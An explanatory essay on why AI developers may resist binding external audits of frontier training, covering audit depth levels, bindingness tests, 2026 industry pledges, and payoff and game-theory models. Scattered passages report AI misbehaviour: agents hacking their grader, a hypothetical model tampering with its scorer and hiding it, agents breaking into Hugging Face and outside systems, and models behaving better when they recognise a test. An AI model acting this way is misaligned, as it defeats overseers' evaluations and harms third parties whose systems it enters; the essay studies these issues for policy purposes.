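# Why AI developers may resist binding external audits of frontier model training

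## What makes an external audit of training binding

In an external audit of model training, an outside body uses non-public information to check whether the way a company builds an AI model meets some standard. The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done comparable work in other industries, but the practice is young in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer shows outsiders more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it has a large say in when the work happens, what it covers and what is published.

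In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted outside evaluators working inside their companies. By early October, both companies were seeking significant control over what those evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company can want an audit without wanting to be bound by it, and a few terms determine whether an audit is binding.

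### What there is to inspect

A training run is the process, lasting weeks or months, in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Typically, the model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then goes through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A task and its scoring together are called a reward environment. During the run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints.

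Someone who tests only the finished model usually works through an API, a connection for sending in prompts and getting back answers. That is enough to learn whether the model will write a working computer virus on request. It is not enough to learn how the model came to behave as it does. Suppose that in the third week of a run the model discovered it could pass a coding task by tampering with the scoring program, and the tampering earned a reward. The engineers noticed, and trained the model until it stopped doing this in their tests. The outside tester meets a well-behaved model and has no way to tell whether it lost the habit or learned when to hide it. The example is invented but not far-fetched: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes OpenAI agents that tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating their performance. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

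An auditor of training would want to see most of the following:

- Checkpoints, to find out when an ability or a bad habit first appeared, and to test versions that have no safeguards yet.
- Training data, to see what the model learned from and whether test questions had leaked into it.
- Reward environments, to see which behaviour actually earned a reward.
- Transcripts of the model's attempts, with its written reasoning where there is any.
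- Monitoring records, which show what the developer's alarms flagged and what the staff did next.
- The staff themselves, since a written policy and the way people make decisions can be quite different things.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 list of what it has agreed to open to outsiders: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers responsible. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, is to check four claims, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that "training did not incentivize subversion." Nobody could settle that claim from the finished model alone, because it concerns what the reward environments reinforced.

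An auditor with access to training can also examine models that the public never uses. A developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor correctly finds the flagship product safe but misses a riskier system that the developer also runs. A finding made during a training run is more useful to everyone else and more expensive for the developer, because the developer can still change or stop the run.

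### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field often use these words loosely. For Brundage and colleagues, evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it; the result might be a score on a set of hacking tasks. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, for instance the developer's figure for how much computing power a run used. An audit may include both, but it is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, and it ends in a conclusion about whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. That last part is what matters for bindingness. A score of 60% is neither good nor bad until somebody has said what score is too high. Once there is a standard, the auditor can reach an adverse finding, a conclusion that the run or a safeguard fails it. (Adverse findings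 can be mistaken, which is one of the better reasons a developer might have for not wanting to be bound by them.)

An internal audit uses the same methods as an external one, but the auditor works for the company. Insiders know where to look and do not need a confidentiality agreement. However, their employer pays them and has a launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. In an essay, Amodei concedes a version of this problem with Anthropic's published risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

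In embedded evaluation, an outsider works inside the company for a period, with access to staff and internal systems, and may evaluate, verify or carry out a full audit while there. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank supervisor acts for a regulator, whereas an embedded evaluator works under a contract with the AI company.

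Audits also differ in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can place in their conclusions. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems or runs | $300,000–600,000 |
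| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
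| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They also admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, because the auditor accepts much of what the company says without verifying it.

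The levels measure what an auditor can know, without requiring the developer to act on it. A company could in principle host the most searching AAL-4 inspection and then change nothing. But an audit's depth still affects how binding it is, because a law that made AAL-1 audits compulsory would bind developers only to what a few weeks of API access can reveal.

### Four tests of a binding audit

An audit is binding if someone other than the developer will penalize the developer for refusing, editing, redefining or ignoring it.

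Whether an audit is binding depends partly on whether the developer can refuse access. Refusal includes less open forms, such as delaying the visit, leaving a system out of scope, or inviting only auditors who seem friendly. Brundage and colleagues borrow a remedy from financial auditing, where an auditor who meets an unjustified refusal should draw an adverse inference and report accordingly. This does not force the developer to grant access, but it gives refusal a consequence if somebody acts on the report.

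Whether an audit is binding depends partly on whether the developer can control the findings. A chance to correct factual errors doesn't give the developer that control, and any fair process offers one. Redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication, is harder to judge because a detail of how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The answer depends on who makes the final decision about a redaction and whether readers can learn that something important is missing.

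Whether an audit is binding depends partly on whether the developer can change the standard it is audited against. For lack of a better standard, audits often use the developer's own published safety framework, which states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The developer can replace the framework unless something prevents it.

An audit is more binding if an adverse finding has consequences. A regulator might halt the training run or levy a fine, or an insurer might withdraw cover. Bad publicity can also hurt a company badly, but it is a weaker consequence because nobody has undertaken to impose it, so the developer may gamble that the story will pass.

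Three invented arrangements show how the tests come apart.

An audit is not binding if the developer controls the findings, even when it cannot refuse access. For example, an auditor might be free to visit on any day, open any checkpoint and question any engineer, but be forbidden by contract to tell anyone outside the company what she found. Such an audit will probably have no consequences either, since customers and officials cannot react to a report they never see. The report need not be public, though. If the auditor sent it in full to a regulator with the power to stop the training run, the public's ignorance would matter much less.

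An audit isn't binding if the developer can change the standard the auditor applies, even if she can publish everything she finds. Suppose the developer's safety framework promises to halt training once a checkpoint can break into a company network unaided. In week six, a checkpoint succeeds in three attempts out of ten. The developer amends the framework to say "in most attempts", and the auditor accurately reports that the run complies. The audit still has some value because she can also report that the threshold changed, and some readers will draw their own conclusions, but the run continues.

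A law can require developers to admit auditors and still let them control the standard they are audited against. Suppose a statute requires every frontier developer to admit an accredited auditor once a year, let the full report go to a state agency, and pay a fine for each breach of its framework, which it may revise at any time. A developer that expects to breach its framework can revise it first and avoid the fine. The statute therefore secures access and reporting, but it doesn't hold developers to a fixed standard, which makes the penalty largely ineffective.

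A developer needs only one way out of an audit, so strong terms on three of the tests cannot make up for a weak one on the fourth. But an audit can meet each test partly or fully. For example, making revisions take effect only for the next training run would fix much of what is wrong with the hypothetical statute.

### The pledges of 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January. In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

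On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. In the first step, each frontier developer commits to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators. Amodei gives METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which is roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. That assessment would cover "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The other two steps require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

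Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish findings free of the company's editorial control. Reuters describes this right slightly more narrowly, as a right to publish "key findings". Its article, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

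Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also answered on 12 September. He agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. His reply matched the plan only on these points, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that it was not a full endorsement. OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" some days later.

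Of the four tests, Anthropic's pledge concedes most on findings. It also concedes a good deal on entry, although the company still chooses who comes in. It concedes less on the standard, because the company decides which practices to claim. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which evaluators are to check whether a company follows the practices "they claim to be following". The pledge is also unilateral, so by default it has no outside enforcer.

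NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November for a pilot programme that many safety researchers consider far short of what Altman had promised. The same month, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles, including testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He described Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

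## What a developer gains and loses by being bound

A developer that lets auditors in faces some drawbacks whether or not it has promised to obey them. Outsiders see its secrets, its engineers spend time in interviews, and the auditors may record something embarrassing. It also gets some of the benefits either way, since customers and officials tend to think better of a company that allows audits. Being bound adds an obligation to act on adverse findings.

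Much of the recent evidence on costs comes from Anthropic, because it decided to sell shares. Before a company can offer stock to the American public, it has to file an S-1, a registration statement that warns investors of anything that might hurt the business. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft on 1 June, and the public version followed on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies write these sections to be exhaustive, so they list remote dangers alongside likely ones. The S-1 is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic thinks could cost it money, but not of how likely it thinks each risk is.

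### What an audit costs

Developers may worry that an audit will expose their trade secrets. From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic's AI models were improving and how much of the speed came from AI doing the research. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

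Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The second argument is about safety, but both justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. The redactions also hid the material from the public but not from METR, so they are stronger evidence of harm from publishing than of harm from giving auditors access.

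Auditors can also be a security risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that spies might take jobs at the company under false names or press employees for data. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access would be open to the same pressure. However, a few evaluators would add little to a workforce of about 5,300, a figure from the filing that thezvi cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

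In 2026, an outside evaluation partner misconfigured cybersecurity tests and left four AI models connected to the open internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The models got into real systems belonging to other organisations, and one used a password it found to gain administrator access. Anthropic then suspended some evaluations and its riskier reward environments. A developer could cite this accident as a reason to run its own hacking tests, but it is a poor reason to keep out an auditor who reads training records and interviews staff, because that work doesn't require connecting a model to anything.

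Staff time costs very little by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment. Even the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the deepest audits is small for a company with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

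Delaying a training run costs much more. Under one computing deal, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed in this way, while its revenue depends largely on how much customers use, a mismatch that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes in the filing. A month's delay would not waste the full amount, because the company could use the chips for other runs or to serve customers.

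The larger loss is probably the late release. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from AI models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, Amodei writes that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He says this probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months, though he was defending his company's record and had a reason to make the loss sound large. Anthropic also chose this delay and could plan around it, whereas an auditor's finding might arrive in the last week of a training run.

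Written audit findings can become evidence in court. In an American civil case, the injured party's lawyers can usually demand relevant documents, and a report that warned of the fault that caused the harm would help them show that the company knew about it. Outside reviewers do publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising an argument rather than a product, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still quote that sentence in court. This possibility makes findings riskier to ignore, so even a voluntary audit puts some pressure on a developer to comply. It also gives a nervous legal department a reason to prefer no audit at all.

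Bad news costs a company most just before a share offering. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives 16 November as the reported date of Anthropic's offering and gives estimates of its value from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower estimate, an audit finding that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion, which is nearly what Anthropic pays SpaceXAI in five months.

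METR published its report eleven days before that date, but the case is weak evidence either way on whether the offering affected Anthropic's behaviour. The report's main conclusion, that Anthropic's AI models were improving about twice as fast as before, is hardly bad news for an investor. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, as ETV Bharat notes, and this more awkward finding was still published. OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak, and will face the same incentive then.

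### What an audit earns

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that safety is good for business because companies want AI models they can control and understand. If he is right, an audit lets a developer prove that its models have these qualities, which its rivals can only claim. Brundage and colleagues expect this to help most in selling to governments and regulated industries, and they point out that a shared audit saves each customer from investigating an AI system separately.

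Customers can also resent safety measures that get in their way. Anthropic's filters against bioweapons research also block some legitimate biology, and Amodei complains in the same reply that competitors sometimes advertise looser filters to win business from Anthropic. An audit would annoy customers in this way only if an adverse finding delayed something they wanted to buy.

Insurers have a more direct use for audits. Some refuse to cover AI harms at all, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers the standardised data they need to set a price. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. An audit might therefore help a developer insure against ordinary failures, but not against a loss too large for insurers to pay.

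Investors might reward a binding audit if they feared a disaster more than a delay, but Anthropic doesn't seem to expect them to. In thezvi's reading of its S-1, the company accepts embedded evaluators, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and would slow down further only if the whole industry did. There is even less evidence about recruits. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that has accepted outside checks. Anthropic lists failing to keep key staff among its risks, but that doesn't show that an audit would keep anyone.

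A developer that accepts audits can hope for contracts and gentler rules from governments. In September 2026 six companies signed a document at the White House in which they promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the document signalled there would be no government regulation for now. The promise may have helped to prevent regulation, though an administration that disliked regulation might have held back anyway. Good relations with governments also depend on more than audits. Anthropic has been in open conflict with the Pentagon since it refused to allow its AI models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the company has warned that customers may delay purchases because of the dispute.

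An external audit can benefit a developer regardless of what anyone thinks of the company, because the auditor may find a fault while it is still cheap to fix. Anthropic tells investors, in a passage quoted by The New Republic, that it may discover some of its models' abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems in pre-release tests, and that the developers fixed them before launch.

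A developer can get nearly all of this without being bound. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal AI models for a pilot exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They presumably thought the benefits of giving access outweighed the drawbacks. Being bound adds an assurance that the company will act on a finding even when acting is expensive. Only the extra trust from this assurance counts in favour of being bound, and none of the evidence above measures it.

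### A payoff model

A simple payoff model shows how the costs and gains combine. It uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that an audit of a training run ends in an adverse finding.
- D is what it costs the developer to obey the finding, mostly through delay and retraining.
- L is what the developer itself can expect to lose if it ignores the finding, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on.
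- T is the value of the extra trust that being bound earns.

Suppose the auditor has reached an adverse finding. Under voluntary terms, the developer compares D, what it would lose by obeying the finding, with L, what it stands to lose by ignoring it. It obeys without being forced if D is smaller and ignores the finding if L is smaller. A bound developer loses D in both cases.

A developer therefore loses nothing extra by being bound when D is below L. When D is above L, it loses an extra D − L each time there is an adverse finding. An adverse finding has probability q, so the expected extra loss is q × (D − L), and the developer accepts a binding audit if T is larger than that loss.

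The following numbers are invented. Let q be 0.2, D $2 billion, L $0.5 billion and T $0.2 billion. (For scale, $2 billion is a little under three weeks of payments under the SpaceXAI arrangement.) The right-hand column shows the case where a new liability law makes it easier for injured people to sue, raising L to $1.5 billion.

| Invented figures, per run | Base case | With the liability law |
|---|---|---|
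| Expected cost if free to ignore findings (q × L) | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |
| Expected cost if bound to obey (q × D) | $0.4bn | $0.4bn |
| Extra cost of being bound, q × (D − L) | $0.3bn | $0.1bn |
| Value of extra trust (T) | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| Decision | Refuses, by $0.1bn | Accepts, by $0.1bn |

In the base case, the developer would also change its mind if the extra trust were worth more than $0.3 billion, or if fewer than about 13% of audits produced adverse findings. If only L changes, the developer's decision changes at L = $1 billion.

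Liability makes this developer willing to be bound but leaves it worse off. Before the law, the developer refused the binding audit and expected to lose $0.1 billion per run from ignored findings. After the law, it accepts the audit, pays an expected $0.4 billion for obeying and gets back $0.2 billion in trust, so it is $0.1 billion worse off than before. Such a company would probably lobby against the law, then sign up for binding audits if the law passed anyway.

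The payoff model leaves out rivals, who would raise D if they used a delay to overtake the developer. It also holds q fixed, but a developer that expects a binding audit might take more care and so receive fewer adverse findings. The developer would then lose less by being bound than the table shows, though taking more care also costs money.

### When the harm falls on other people

L includes only the developer's own losses. Suppose that in the base case, ignoring the finding would also do an expected $4 billion of harm to other people (another invented figure). Obeying would then cost $2 billion and prevent $4.5 billion of expected losses, so the public would want the developer to obey. The developer would still save $1.5 billion by ignoring the finding, because other people would bear $4 billion of those losses.

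Binding terms are worth fighting over only in cases like this, where D is larger than L but smaller than L plus the harm to others. If D is below L, the developer obeys anyway and the binding clause changes nothing. If the harm to others were only $1 billion, a binding audit would force the developer to give up $2 billion to prevent $1.5 billion of losses.

The worst AI accidents would probably leave most of the harm with other people. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people it hurts, and insurers may be unable to make up the difference. Competitors could suffer too. Anthropic expects that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News, so a developer considering a risky training run ignores some of the harm it could do to its rivals. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s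 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing's 93-page inventory of risks has little about the risks to everyone else. An S-1 is meant to inform investors, so the complaint is a bit unfair to Anthropic, but it describes exactly the gap between what a developer could lose and the harm it could cause.

If a developer's managers care about strangers, they will count some of the harm to others as their own loss, which raises L and makes them more willing to obey an audit finding. Amodei's account of the Mythos delay fits this description, although worry about lawsuits and reputation would also have favored a delay. Under voluntary terms, the public has to rely on the conscience of whoever is in charge when the finding arrives. A company whose managers would obey anyway gives up little by being bound, as long as the findings are sound.

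### Refusing because the tests are poor

Self-interest aside, the best reason for refusing binding audits is that their findings are often unsound. Someone who cared only about the public might still hesitate to let an unreliable test halt a useful training run.

The evaluators who spoke to NPR described the tests as unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that accuracy is getting worse as AI systems grow more complex, because several models acting together produce far more variation than a single chatbot. AI models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic, in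 a draft of its prospectus, called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety.

More access doesn't remove the uncertainty. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's best estimate was that scores on the company's main capability index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' AI models. If a rule halted training whenever progress exceeded 1.5 times the historical rate, whether Anthropic had to stop would depend on a choice of statistical method that experts could defend either way.

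A calculation with invented error rates shows how badly this can go. Suppose that 5% of training runs have a serious fault, that the audit catches 80% of those faults, and that it wrongly flags 17% of sound runs. Out of 1,000 runs:

- 50 have a serious fault. The audit flags 40 of them and misses 10.
- 950 are sound. The audit flags about 162 of them.

The audit flags about 202 runs, or 20%, which is the q of the payoff model. About four-fifths of the flagged runs have nothing seriously wrong, even though the test is fairly good, because sound runs are much more common than faulty ones. Of the $0.4 billion that a bound developer expects to spend on complying, about $0.32 billion goes to delaying and retraining sound AI models. The public also loses if those models would have been useful, and it is falsely reassured about the 10 faulty runs that pass.

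If the false-alarm rate were 2%, the audit would flag 19 sound runs and the same 40 faulty ones, so q would fall to about 6% and two-thirds of the findings would be right. L would rise. In the base case, L was $0.5 billion when only one finding in five was right, which implies that ignoring a real fault would cost the developer about $2.5 billion. If two findings in three were right, ignoring a finding would cost about $1.7 billion on average. The extra cost of being bound would then drop from $0.3 billion to about $0.02 billion, and the developer would readily accept. In this example, better tests increase the developer's willingness more than the liability law did.

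Until then, an auditor could test flagged runs a second time. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, slightly more than half of the runs that failed both would be faulty. But the number of faulty runs that went undetected would rise from 10 to 18. The mistakes might also not be independent, since an AI model that can recognise one test can probably recognise another.

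Developers are partly responsible for the weaknesses they might complain of in external evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra and got four business days, according to NPR. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A company that gives testers four days is not well placed to argue that their results are too rough to act on.

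A more general reply is that an audit can start with facts that are easier to verify and don't require predicting how an AI model will behave. These include how much computing power a run used, whether the developer ran the tests it said it ran, and whether its monitoring covers all its internal systems. Anthropic concedes in the S-1 that its own monitoring does not, as IBTimes UK notes.

Some of METR's findings at Anthropic were much firmer than others. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. Today, a rule could reasonably bind a developer to a finding like the first and treat one like the second as advice.

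The facts that auditors can easily verify mostly concern a developer's honesty and diligence. A developer could run every test it promised, report its computing power accurately, and still train an AI model that causes the harms people fear most. The immature science of testing models matters when deciding which audit findings should be binding, but it is a weak argument against making any of them binding.

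### Whether silence is a sign of guilt

Some economists would expect developers to accept audits without being forced to. A developer whose training runs are sound should be eager to prove it, and outsiders will then assume the worst about any developer that stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out versions of this argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods.

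Suppose five developers each have a different safety grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Each knows its own grade and can prove it. If all five stay silent, customers will assume an average grade of 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 gain by disclosing theirs. Customers then know that the silent developers have grades between 1 and 3 and assume an average of 2, so the developer with grade 3 gains by disclosing too. The average among the silent falls to 1.5, the developer with grade 2 discloses, and customers can infer that the one still silent has grade 1.

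The argument holds only if each developer knows its own grade, can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie. Customers must also know that the developer has this information and draw the right conclusion when it says nothing.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, some companies with middling results stay silent too. Suppose proving a grade reveals trade secrets, which hurts a developer as much as losing 1.25 grades. The developers with grades 4 and 5 still disclose. The developer with grade 3 would end up with the equivalent of 1.75 if it disclosed, so it stays in the silent group, which customers rate at 2. Customers who treat silence as proof of guilt will be wrong about some developers, because the silent group now includes a middling developer as well as the worst.

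Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also fails when outsiders can't tell what a firm knows. If only half of all developers have reliable evidence of their own grade, a silent developer may be hiding a low grade or may have no evidence to show. Customers would then rate a silent developer at about 2.6, so developers that know they deserve a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. The situation in AI is similar, because the evidence is often inconclusive and the public rarely learns which audits took place. Four developers took part in METR's pilot in early 2026, but a list of participants doesn't show whether another company refused or METR never asked it.

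The theory is also hard to apply to binding audits because Grossman and Milgrom were writing about sellers who reveal what they already know, whereas a developer that accepts a binding audit agrees to obey a test that may be wrong. If a developer knows that its run is sound, ignoring an adverse finding would cost it nothing in this simple case, so L is zero. But the audit still has a 17% chance of flagging the run and costing the developer $2 billion, so being bound costs it an expected $0.34 billion. That is more than the $0.2 billion it would gain in trust, and more than the $0.3 billion that being bound costs the developer in the base case, which isn't sure its run is sound. A developer may therefore refuse a binding audit because it trusts its work but not the test, though a developer with something to hide can give the same explanation.

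Even when the premises hold, people may not reason as the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders therefore had an incentive to reveal high numbers, and receivers had good reason to suspect that silence meant a low one.

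Senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Withholding worked because many receivers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high when the sender said nothing. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld the most, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A business that buys an AI model gets much less feedback. If it trusts a developer that has refused an audit, it will probably see nothing go wrong for a long time, whether or not the trust was sensible.

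## How rivals change the decision

Most of the cost of a delay depends on what competitors do in the meantime, which the payoff model leaves out. If only one developer is a month late, customers can buy from somebody else, but they have to wait if every developer is late. A developer may therefore refuse a binding audit that applies only to itself but willingly accept the same audit if it also binds its rivals.

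### A game with two developers

Suppose two similar developers each decide whether to accept binding audits without knowing the other's choice. A developer that accepts must hold each training run until the audit ends. The table gives the payoff to either developer, using invented figures.

| Payoff per run (invented) | If the rival is bound | If the rival is free |
|---|---|---|
| Being bound | +$0.14bn | −$0.10bn |
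| Staying free | +$0.24bn | $0 |

Being bound earns $0.20 billion in trust. For a developer that is bound alone, holding the run costs $0.30 billion. Of this, $0.06 billion is simply lost, for instance through idle chips and postponed sales, and $0.24 billion is business that moves to the free rival. If both developers hold their runs, no business moves and each loses only $0.06 billion. (A developer that is bound alone ends up $0.10 billion down, as in the base case of the payoff model, though here it pays for waiting rather than for obeying a finding.)

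Each developer does better by staying free of binding audits, whatever the other does. If its rival is bound, a developer that stays free gets $0.24 billion instead of $0.14 billion. If its rival is free, it gets nothing instead of losing $0.10 billion. So both stay free, although each would gain $0.14 billion if both were bound. A mutual promise would not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

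Now suppose some large customers start to insist on audited AI models. The free rival still picks up business from the developer that is waiting, but it loses $0.14 billion from these customers, leaving a net gain of only $0.10 billion. If one developer is bound, the other now makes more money by joining it than by staying free and taking its business. Being bound alone still loses money, so each developer will join only if it is sure enough that the other will too, a situation called an assurance game.

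With these figures, a developer gains more by being bound than by staying free only if the chance that its rival will also be bound is above about 71%. If p is that chance, the developer's expected gain is 0.14p − 0.10(1 − p) if it is bound and 0.10p if it stays free, and the two are equal when p is about 0.71. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to join will therefore stay out, even though both would be better off if both joined.

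If one developer visibly binds itself to audits first, its rival will join only if staying free would gain the rival less than the $0.14 billion it would get by joining. That is the case in an assurance game, so one developer can solve the game by going first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would gain $0.24 billion by staying free, so it has no reason to join.

A third developer can make the agreement unprofitable for the two that would sign it. If the third stays outside the agreement and sells a model good enough that some customers won't wait for the other two, the delay costs each of the two $0.22 billion instead of $0.06 billion. Each gains $0.20 billion from increased trust, so each ends up $0.02 billion worse off than if neither were bound, and they would not sign however much they trusted each other.

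A developer that cared only about safety could face the same problem. If a careless rival would take its customers and its technical lead, accepting binding audits alone might leave the public in more danger. This is a coherent reason to refuse, but it also suits a company that would rather not be audited.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can push companies towards good practice as well as away from it, an effect he calls the "race to the top". He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

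In the game, this would mean that a rival loses recruits and customers by staying free of binding audits. If these losses exceed $0.10 billion, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and a company that accepts audits first can lead the others to accept them too.

Altman quickly matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators, but this is weak evidence that recruits or customers changed OpenAI's mind. A pledge commits a company to much less than an audit does, and OpenAI had other reasons to promise something after the Hugging Face break-in.

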